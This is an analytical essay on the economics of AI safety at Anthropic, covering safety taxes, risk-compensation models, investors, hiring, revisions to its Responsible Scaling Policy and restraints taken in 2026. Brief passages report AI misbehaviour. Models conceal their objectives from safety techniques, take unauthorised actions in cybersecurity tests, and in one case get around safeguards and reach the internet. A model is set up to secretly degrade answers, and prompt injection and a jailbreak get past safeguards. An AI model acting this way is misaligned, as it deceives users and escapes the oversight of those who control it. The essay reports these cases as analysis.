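In early 2025 Anthropic tested constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous content. They cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the cost of running the model by about 24% and led it to refuse slightly more ordinary requests. A version from January 2026 was far cheaper to run and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Engineers can therefore greatly reduce both the running cost of a safeguard and the number of ordinary requests it blocks, and a company that needs the safeguard anyway has a strong commercial reason to fund that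 work.

Safety precautions sometimes delay a product. When Anthropic built a version of Claude that could act in the Chrome browser, prompt injections succeeded in 23.6% of its tests without special defences and in 11.2% with them. The company released it to only 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and widened access over the following months. It gave up more potential revenue in 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

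Economists studying AI races call the costs of safety measures a safety tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that the tax can be low or even negative where the market rewards only safe products, as with self-driving cars. Protection against prompt injection is similar because customers value it, while filters against weapons research offer customers little. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the loss of usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, though perhaps not the main one. A researcher who wants to reduce risk without improving the product might therefore prefer safeguards that customers don't value, but a company under pressure is most likely to drop those.

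### When safer models lead developers to take more risk

A safety technique can speed up the race even if it adds nothing to the product. If a developer is holding back a model because it seems dangerous, making the model safer removes the reason to wait. Economists call this risk compensation. Anthropic's rules allow for it. The company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If the safeguards had not been ready, those rules could have delayed the release.

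Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether a breakthrough in safety always leads to safer AI. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains why it might not. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company. Each company could then build the same model as before at lower risk, or a more powerful model at the old risk. Competition can push them all toward more powerful models until the safety benefit is gone.

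Total risk can even go up. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, two companies keep advancing until the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the added danger. Suppose each further year of progress raises a company's profits by 10%, and the yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by two percentage points with every year of progress. The companies stop after five years, when the risk reaches 10% a year, and the total chance of disaster is 22%. Now suppose safety researchers halve the risk at every stage. The companies carry on for ten years, and the total chance of disaster rises to 39%. (The numbers are invented, but the stopping rule comes from the model.)

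Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three racing labs and finds a milder effect. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut that to 63% if the labs did not speed up. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tests with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. The model uses illustrative assumptions, not measurements of how real labs behave.

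Helping the more careful competitor can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues model a government that makes computing power cheaper for one of two developers. A new hire gives a developer the same kind of help, but much less of it. If the favoured developer takes safety much more seriously than its rival, the help usually makes everyone safer. If it is only somewhat more careful, the help often makes everyone less safe, because the rival neglects safety to keep up and the careful developer can't make up for it.

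Developers can be careful in different senses. The result above is about developers who disagree over how hard safety is to achieve. If they disagree instead over how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less careful one, which can then relax, while the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. This is awkward for people who join the lab they trust most. But Jensen and colleagues note that it would not apply to a developer that cared only about safety. Their typical subsidy also halves the price of computing power, which is far more than any employee can do.

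### When safety work still lowers the risk

Risk compensation happens only if developers are holding back. A company that already builds the most powerful model it can cannot speed up, so a safety improvement just makes it safer. Suppose technical limits stop the two companies in the example after five years, regardless of what they want. Halving the risk then cuts the total chance of disaster from 22% to 12%.

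Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most at the companies that care least about safety, since they are already moving as fast as they can, and least at a lab that would otherwise have waited. This favours publishing safety methods for every lab to use over keeping them in the most careful one. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself makes stronger AI possible, as RLHF may have done. In that case, some risk compensation would return, with labs taking more risk because safety has improved.

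Whether a safety improvement lowers the total risk also depends on its size. If the technical limit in the example comes after eight years instead of five, halving the risk at every stage still raises the total chance of disaster from 22% to 27%, because the companies use the improvement to go three years further. Cutting the risk at every stage to a quarter of its original level lowers the total to 15%, because they can't go further than eight years. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between countries, finds the same pattern. Small improvements can raise the total risk, but once the technology is safe enough, every further improvement lowers it. The paper also finds that bitter rivals reach that point sooner than friendlier ones, who have been holding back more.

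The effect also depends on what kind of safety the research provides. Safety improvements raise total risk only in an edge case of Trager's model, which Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. That case requires, among other things, an improvement that works equally well at all levels of capability. A safeguard that fits only today's models gives a company little reason to build a much more capable model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, which raises the level of capability that companies can reach without danger, makes them more likely to hold back at that level. Reducing the danger of going beyond that level has the opposite effect, because it makes racing ahead less frightening.

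Regulation can stop companies from using a safety gain to move faster, provided that it applies to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. Suitable standards for both can make it safer and help it perform better than it would without regulation.

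Evidence from other industries is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out most of the benefit of new car safety rules by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. Cars may be a poor guide to AI, because ordinary drivers gain little by going faster, while an AI company can gain a great deal.

Finally, developers respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk. A technique that only hides bad behaviour from testers gives a lab false confidence and a reason to hurry, while a test that reveals a hidden danger makes a cautious lab slow down, even though the model has not become more dangerous.

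## Safety reputation as a source of money and staff

Some safety work brings in revenue by making Claude a better product. A reputation for safety could also help Anthropic more directly, by attracting investors, recruits and customers who want to deal with a careful company. How much it has helped depends on which of them would have gone elsewhere if Anthropic had equally good models and equally high pay but no reputation for safety.

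### The first investors

Reputation probably mattered most at the start, when Anthropic had no product. Its first funding round raised $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who had funded AI risk research for years, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, supplied about $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in April 2022, and received non-voting shares.

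Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all took AI risk seriously, and they would have had less reason to back a company that didn't. But Anthropic may not have needed them. In an online reply to a critic of the early backers, Tallinn wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative worlds venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the beginning, perhaps at a higher valuation. As he understood it, the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to shape their early strategy.

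Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He expects to have more to give if AI advances quickly, which is also when he thinks the world will most need the money.

Tallinn's claim about venture capital is more convincing for his own round than for FTX's. Venture capitalists were backing young language-model companies at the time, but usually with less money. Cohere raised $40 million in September 2021, and Adept raised $65 million the following April. Huge investments in AI companies without products mostly came after ChatGPT, such as the $1 billion that Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised in 2024. Anthropic could probably have replaced Tallinn's money in 2021. Replacing $500 million in early 2022 would have been much harder, and without it the company might have trained its first large models later.

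Tallinn concedes that his critics have a fair point if investors should choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. This idea comes from functional decision theory, an unorthodox theory of rational choice. A company can easily replace one worried investor but may struggle to replace all of them, just as a lab can replace one applicant more easily than twenty. Tallinn also thinks it plausible, though unclear, that having investors known to worry about AI helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

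Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for simpler reasons. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely, and he worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. Tallinn admitted that the signal of approval had made him hesitate too. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, but he accepts that a difference may yet become apparent. His endorsement may have mattered more than his money, because venture capitalists could have replaced the money but had no standing in AI safety.

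### From Google and Amazon to the stock market

After 2022 most of the money came from investors with no particular connection to AI safety. These are the main steps:

| Date | Sum | Main investors | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt | Not announced |
| April 2022 | $580 million | FTX | Not announced |
| 2023 | Up to $6.3 billion | Amazon, Google | Not announced |
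| November 2024 | $4 billion | Amazon | Not announced |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, Coatue | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | Stock market | $1.3 trillion to $1.76 trillion |

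By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its shares began trading. The first two rounds, which included every early investor who worried about AI, made up about 0.5% of that.

Google and Amazon had strong commercial reasons to invest. Both rent computing power to Anthropic, so some of the money they invest comes back as revenue, and their cloud customers get a strong alternative to OpenAI's models. By the spring of 2026 Amazon had invested $13 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Google had committed $40 billion, three quarters of it dependent on milestones. A company with Anthropic's models and no interest in safety could have expected similar offers.

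Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics* that investors paid a premium for Anthropic's safety reputation between 2021 and 2023 because the alternative was a frontier with no safety-minded lab. He expects the premium to shrink now that safety mainly limits what Anthropic can sell and to whom.

Investors did pay less per dollar of Anthropic's revenue in May than in February. The February valuation was about 38 times revenue, using Dubach's figure of roughly $10 billion a year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the May valuation at 20.5 times revenue, which had by then reached a rate of $47 billion a year. But investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, whatever its reputation, so the fall is only weak support for Dubach.

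Ratings by SaferAI, which grades how well AI developers manage risk, offer another test. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, because the company had replaced precise thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its safety policy. Investors valued it at $380 billion that month, and neither the lower scores nor the policy change visibly hurt its ability to raise money. Investors may still have thought Anthropic safer than its rivals, but they evidently weren't paying for the practices that SaferAI measures.

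The founders' reputation may have influenced the terms of the investments more than their size. Under the share structure in Anthropic's filing, its strategic business partners mostly hold stock without votes, and the founders keep a narrow majority of votes on most matters. Investors who accept such terms presumably trust the founders or badly want the shares. Investors also accepted founder control at Google and Facebook, so a safety mission isn't needed to persuade them. But the terms matter for safety, because leaders can give up profit more easily when investors can't replace them.

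### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

In its October filing, Anthropic had to promote its mission to people mainly interested in profit. It described its unusual ownership structure as part of its commitment to safety, and created a class of shares that lets employees vote on limited matters.

The State of AI had pointed out that Anthropic would face a dilemma in its filing. Describing the danger as its own staff do would give hostile lawyers and senators a document to use against it, while playing the danger down would contradict what its head of alignment science had already said on record. Anthropic ended up somewhere in between. The filing warned of existential risk and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern, but Mowshowitz thinks it mentioned the risk only briefly and understated what the company would be willing to give up for safety. He thinks Anthropic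 was trying to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company.

According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that Claude does a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It doubted that the insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident, and it listed damage to Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business.

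A reputation for safety makes an accident more expensive. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures by AI agents to damage customers' trust in the company, among other things, and notes that safety is central to its brand. Even shareholders who care only about money therefore have some reason to want precautions, but the company also has a reason to keep quiet about problems that outsiders haven't noticed.

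### Who moves to Anthropic and who stays

The best evidence that a reputation for safety attracts staff comes from people who left senior jobs at a rival. Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence until he resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue that work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August and said he wanted to concentrate on alignment. OpenAI already offered them leading models and very high pay, so those can't easily explain why they moved. However, Schulman left Anthropic after only about six months.

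Anthropic's early recruits had similar motives. Nolan reports that most came from the AI safety community, and that the company had a safety team before it had a product. One person who joined in 2021 wrote that joining had seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. This employee had listed in advance some grounds for quitting, including a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's safety policy and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. Such statements are useful but limited evidence, because people rarely say they took a job for the money. Nobody has published a proper survey of why Anthropic's staff joined.

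The available statistics look very good for Anthropic. The first column below comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, and covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. The second comes from Zeki's data on research and advanced engineering staff, reported by Fortune (2026). It covers 2025 for every company except DeepMind, whose figure is for the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Still there after two years | Arrivals for each departure |
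|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Retention at Anthropic is only two percentage points higher than at DeepMind, and Anthropic was very small in those years. If SignalFire counted 150 Anthropic recruits, the gap amounts to three people. The gap with OpenAI is large enough to be meaningful, though Anthropic's early staff also had shares that were rising quickly in value, which gave them another reason to stay.

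The ratio of arrivals to departures depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. Two companies might each have 1,000 researchers and lose 50 of them in a year. If one hires 1,100 people, roughly doubling its size, its ratio is 22. If the other hires 100, its ratio is 2, even though its researchers were no more likely to leave. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the spring of 2023, and slower hiring may explain much of the fall since then.

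SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely in DeepMind's case. If these figures compare the number of people who moved, part of the difference comes from the companies' sizes. Suppose OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic. If engineers at both were equally willing to switch, four would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI, so an eight-to-one ratio would mean that OpenAI's engineers were only twice as likely to switch. SignalFire's researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, said some of the movement was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup", but found its scale striking.

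Researchers have continued to move to Anthropic. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers who leave DeepMind now go there. These figures show that Anthropic is a very popular employer, but they would look much the same if people were joining for its models, the pay or an expected rise in its share price rather than its safety reputation.

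### Mission and pay

In the summer of 2025, Meta made enormous offers to researchers at rival labs, including Anthropic. Amodei refused to match them because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. According to OODA Loop, he said employees were staying anyway. Those who turned down much higher salaries were presumably getting something else from the job.

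Anthropic staff who refused Meta's offer could have done so out of idealism, because they expected their shares to rise, or both. Between March and September 2025 Anthropic's valuation tripled, and by the following May it was nearly sixteen times the March figure. Ignoring the effect of new shares, an employee with $1 million in stock in March 2025 had more than $15 million fourteen months later. Nobody could have been sure of this in advance, but the staff knew how quickly revenue was growing.

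By 2026 Anthropic was also paying base salaries of more than $400,000 (Fortune, 2026), so a researcher who joined for the mission didn't have to give up much pay. Amodei seems to doubt that most newcomers join for the mission. *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026), an article on the competition for AI researchers, reports that he warned internally that more and more people were coming for the money.

Anthropic's most famous recruits of 2026 aren't mainly known for worrying about catastrophe. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined in May to work on AI research. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins with AI, announced in June that he was leaving Google for Anthropic. But OpenAI was attracting famous researchers too. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, chose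 OpenAI within the same week. In July, according to 新智元, Lilian Weng joined OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement, although she had once led safety work there and could presumably have gone to Anthropic.

Reputation can still attract people who don't think much about extinction. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) describes a surge of candidates for Anthropic and suggests that its "seemingly principled stance" has improved its image. The article also mentions Karpathy's arrival and the company's momentum, and it can't show how much each of the three contributed. An engineer choosing between two rich companies with similar models may well prefer the one that friends admire, so a small difference in reputation could decide many close choices, even if pay and models explain why the engineer considered both companies.

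Concern for safety probably motivated Anthropic's first few hundred employees to join much more than the thousands who followed. If most new recruits come for good pay and interesting work, they would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, so hiring them moves effort between labs without adding much to the total. The critics' argument that Anthropic's reputation draws people into capabilities work they would refuse elsewhere is therefore strongest for the early years and for the minority who still join because of the mission.

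Anthropic's stock market listing may change who stays. Palazzolo notes in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that it made many employees millionaires. Both those who came for the money and those who lost faith in the mission but stayed for their shares may soon have enough money to leave. If the company loses more of the employees who lost faith than of those who came for the money, its staff will become less likely to object to risky decisions.

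### Whether businesses pay for safety

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which have more to lose from a careless supplier than someone who uses a chatbot at home. Inter Capital, an investment firm, says Anthropic appeals to regulated industries partly because of its legal form, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its published safety research. Dubach lists the drug companies Pfizer and Novo Nordisk and the insurer AIG among Anthropic's customers. But he also says that Anthropic won such contracts in competitive trials, and that AIG reported handling some insurance work eight to ten times faster in a pilot. Results like these could be enough to persuade a business to buy, even if it had no interest in Anthropic's views on extinction.

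When a bank or hospital asks for a safe AI model, it mostly means one that keeps its data private, follows instructions and doesn't invent facts. Anthropic's founders feared that companies would build AI that nobody could control. A company can be very good at meeting the customer's requirements and still be building AI of that kind.

Claude's greatest commercial success has been in programming, where reputation probably matters least, because programmers can see within minutes whether the code works. Inter Capital cites surveys in which Claude's share of businesses' AI coding work ranges from 42% to 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI. Claude Code's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026.

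Anthropic's reputation for safety evidently didn't make up for disappointing models in the third quarter of 2026, though the comparison between reputation and quality is rough. The company earned about $17 billion that quarter, according to figures in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), but its growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers disliking several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic still had its reputation for safety for most of the quarter, since Jacob Coxon didn't resign until September 8.

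Customers can also leave easily. Kedrosky (2026) points out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage. They can send their next request to a competitor without waiting for a contract to end.

Reputation could still help earlier in a sale. A cautious company might try only two or three suppliers and include Anthropic because the company's lawyers are comfortable with it. If Anthropic's model then did best in the trial, anyone reading the sales figures would attribute the contract to the model, even though Anthropic would not have been in the trial without its reputation. The effect of reputation could therefore be considerable and almost impossible to measure.

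### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute is still in the courts. A federal court in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation in September.

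Anthropic told investors that the conflict could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the cases end. It warned that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company has legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't show that customers left.

Total demand rose fast during the dispute. AlgeriaTech reports that Anthropic's revenue went from a rate of $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. Mowshowitz puts growth in the third quarter at 45%, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. Revenue for the first half was $16.3 billion, so the first quarter brought in about $4.7 billion. Sales in the first full quarter after the break with the Pentagon were therefore about two and a half times those of the quarter before.

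Some of the new customers may have come because of the dispute. Claude went to the top of Apple's American app store within days, when Anthropic's defiance of the government was widely known. But consumers bring in only part of the company's revenue, and the growth in programming had begun months earlier. The figures rule out a collapse in demand, but they can't show whether Anthropic would have grown even faster without the dispute, particularly among companies that do business with the military.

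If the refusal attracted customers, it cost Anthropic less than it seemed to, which makes it weaker evidence that the company is willing to sacrifice profit. The added business would also help the race to the top, because rivals have more reason to copy a principled stand when it is profitable. When it refused, however, Anthropic could hardly have known how the public would react, and the possible losses were large, so the decision still counts in its favour.

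### Thompson's argument about conviction

The business analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's own belief in its commitment to safety is an advantage in itself, because it gives the company licence to pursue its commercial interests aggressively and even to challenge the American government.

Thompson begins with the cynics, who think Anthropic exaggerates the danger of its models to advertise them. In April 2026, Anthropic declared Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and in June it sold the public a version with safeguards, called Fable. Someone soon found a way around the safeguards. The government then ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and to comply, the company had to disable the model for all customers. Anthropic protested that the flaws the model had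 found after the safeguards were bypassed were minor, and that other public models could find them too. The cynics wondered why Anthropic had released a model it thought so dangerous, and why it objected when the government stepped in.

Thompson finds the cynics' suspicion understandable but thinks Anthropic's caution about Mythos was probably justified. He attributes the later release to ordinary economics. Labs spend billions on models that competitors soon distil and offer cheaply, so a lab needs a lasting source of profit to survive. In the long run, he expects most of the value to go to whoever deals directly with the user. Any lab in that position would want to release its best model to customers. He thinks Anthropic is unusual in how it justifies doing so.

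The mechanism resembles the altruistic duty to stay ahead that Shaya Zarkesh described from inside the company, in which winning customers becomes a way to protect humanity. Zarkesh considers this dangerous, while Thompson is mainly interested in why it works so well commercially.

A sceptic could object that Thompson's theory uses conviction to explain opposite actions, both Anthropic's ability to compete hard when it releases a model and its defiance of the Pentagon, which lost it government business. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which of the two Anthropic would do. It does predict that Anthropic's staff will accept aggressive decisions more readily than people with the same fears would at OpenAI or Google. Mikhail Samin's unsourced claim about people who do capabilities work only at Anthropic fits this prediction.

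The belief that staying ahead is the safer choice could speed Anthropic up even if customers and investors didn't care about safety, because it could make talented people who fear AI willing to build it quickly. This could be true even if good models and high pay explain nearly all of the company's sales and most of its recent hiring. But if those people stopped believing that staying ahead was safer, they could slow the company down, and they would have much more reason to do so than recruits who came for the money.

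## Whether the lab would give up its lead for safety

People who join Anthropic because they fear AI are betting that the company will use its position to advance safety when it matters, even if that means losing the position. Its record contains evidence for and against that expectation.

| Commitments loosened or dropped | Restraints accepted |
|---|---|
| By March 2024: stopped keeping its public models behind its rivals' | April to June 2026: kept Mythos-class models from general release |
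| 2024 and 2025: relaxed parts of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | Summer 2026: paused some training and moved staff to security |
| February 2026: dropped the commitment to pause alone | Autumn 2026: let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| September 2026: stopped insisting on keeping business customers' data | November 2026: delayed its next pretraining run |

### What people heard about the frontier

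In 2022 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", building far bigger models than other organisations, or stirring up excitement about them. He wanted Anthropic's models to be close enough to the best available that safety research on them would be useful.

Some people who talked to him thought he had made a firmer commitment. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, spoke to him that October and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but release only second-best ones until someone else had raised the standard. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the first investors, had the same impression. So did Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, according to one of the company's critics.

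The first two generations of Claude fitted this description. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than GPT-4. Some employees later said that the company had held back for a while but had never explicitly committed to doing so.

Nobody has produced a written promise, and memories of conversations are weak evidence of exact words. But Gwern and Moskovitz remembered much the same policy. Amodei may have described an intention in terms that sounded like a promise, then changed his mind as the market changed. That would be a much smaller fault than lying, but investors and recruits who relied on the intention would still have been misled, and Anthropic didn't announce that it had changed its plans.

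### The Responsible Scaling Policy

A written commitment is easier to check. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a similar framework. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop.

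Anthropic relaxed several details before it changed the commitment itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and allowed six months instead of three between full assessments. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its stricter security standard, it decided that the standard didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders.

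Anthropic defended these changes by arguing, for instance, that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards. It also added new thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. Still, rewriting a security standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion, even if the new wording is sensible.

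In version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause by itself. It argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

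Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, point out in their analysis of the new version, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that the old promise always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

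Version 3.0 mainly changed Anthropic's default from strong safeguards to weaker ones. Anthropic could previously weaken its safeguards if rivals didn't match them, whereas it will now add more if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. For example, it no longer commits to security that could stop a hostile state from stealing its models, and instead recommends that standard to the whole industry.

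Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to support most of it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports in which it has to explain why it went ahead. The reports also cover models it uses only internally if those models pose significant extra risks. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest policy than a strict one that the company won't follow.

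They also list what the world lost. A pause would have been a believable signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and might have moved governments to act. A report that admits to high risk and then justifies carrying on won't have the same effect. And if collective action is the problem, they argue, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation than it was. (Amodei's proposals for legislation came nine months later.)

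Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that they had spent a long time asking employees whether Anthropic had broken a promise not to push the frontier. In almost every conversation, the employees said that any such promise had been vague, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment and people should hold the company to it.

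Employees had used the written promise to reassure people about the unwritten one, and then the company withdrew the written promise too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

Anthropic published the change with its reasons. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The strongest evidence against the bet is that Anthropic gave up the commitment for fear of that situation, before anyone could see whether the company would have kept it.

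### Thirty days of customers' data

Anthropic made a smaller retreat over privacy. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company began on June 9, 2026 to keep everything customers sent to these models, and everything the models produced, for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. The rule mostly affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes customers' objections to Anthropic's data retention requirement. In August, OpenAI announced a way to monitor its frontier models without keeping customers' text. Anthropic dropped its requirement the following month, less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement combines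 automated monitoring with the option of storing the data in a cloud that the customer controls. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in late November that business customers could now use the replacement.

If the new monitoring catches as much misuse as the old rule did, nobody is less safe. It might catch less, because an attack spread over many customers is harder to investigate when each holds its own records. Either way, Anthropic had presented the rule as part of its safety work and dropped it soon after a competitor offered better terms. The episode offers little evidence about catastrophic risk, but some about how long an unpopular safeguard lasts when customers can go elsewhere.

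Anthropic made another, more creditable reversal in June. It had set up Fable 5 to recognise requests for help developing frontier language models and give worse answers without telling users. After an outcry it apologised and made the limits visible, though Willison (2026) thought it should have dropped them altogether. Such limits may slow other developers, but they also protect Anthropic's position, so they aren't a sacrifice.

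### The restraints of 2026

When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, it gave up two months of sales of a model that customers badly wanted, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. This was probably Anthropic's most commercially costly act of restraint. But a restricted release doesn't stop a company from using a model for its own research, so the decision may not have slowed Anthropic's progress.

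Anthropic slowed some of its research over the summer. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It then paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to security and safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

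Taking people off pretraining is a sacrifice, and the opposite of what Anthropic did in 2024, when it borrowed safety staff to help finish a model. But the 150 engineers were only around 3% of the company, the moves were temporary, and they came after something had gone wrong.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. It seems to have been more cautious than it let on, which is odd for a company that hopes to lead by example.

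The outside evaluators took up little of Anthropic's time, so letting them in is better evidence that the company is open than that it is willing to fall behind. Their access matters to the bet mainly because someone whose career doesn't depend on Anthropic may now see whether the company ignores a warning.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

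In the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay, assumed to be six weeks, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The project estimates a larger effect for the waiting period. If Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was rapidly taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work.

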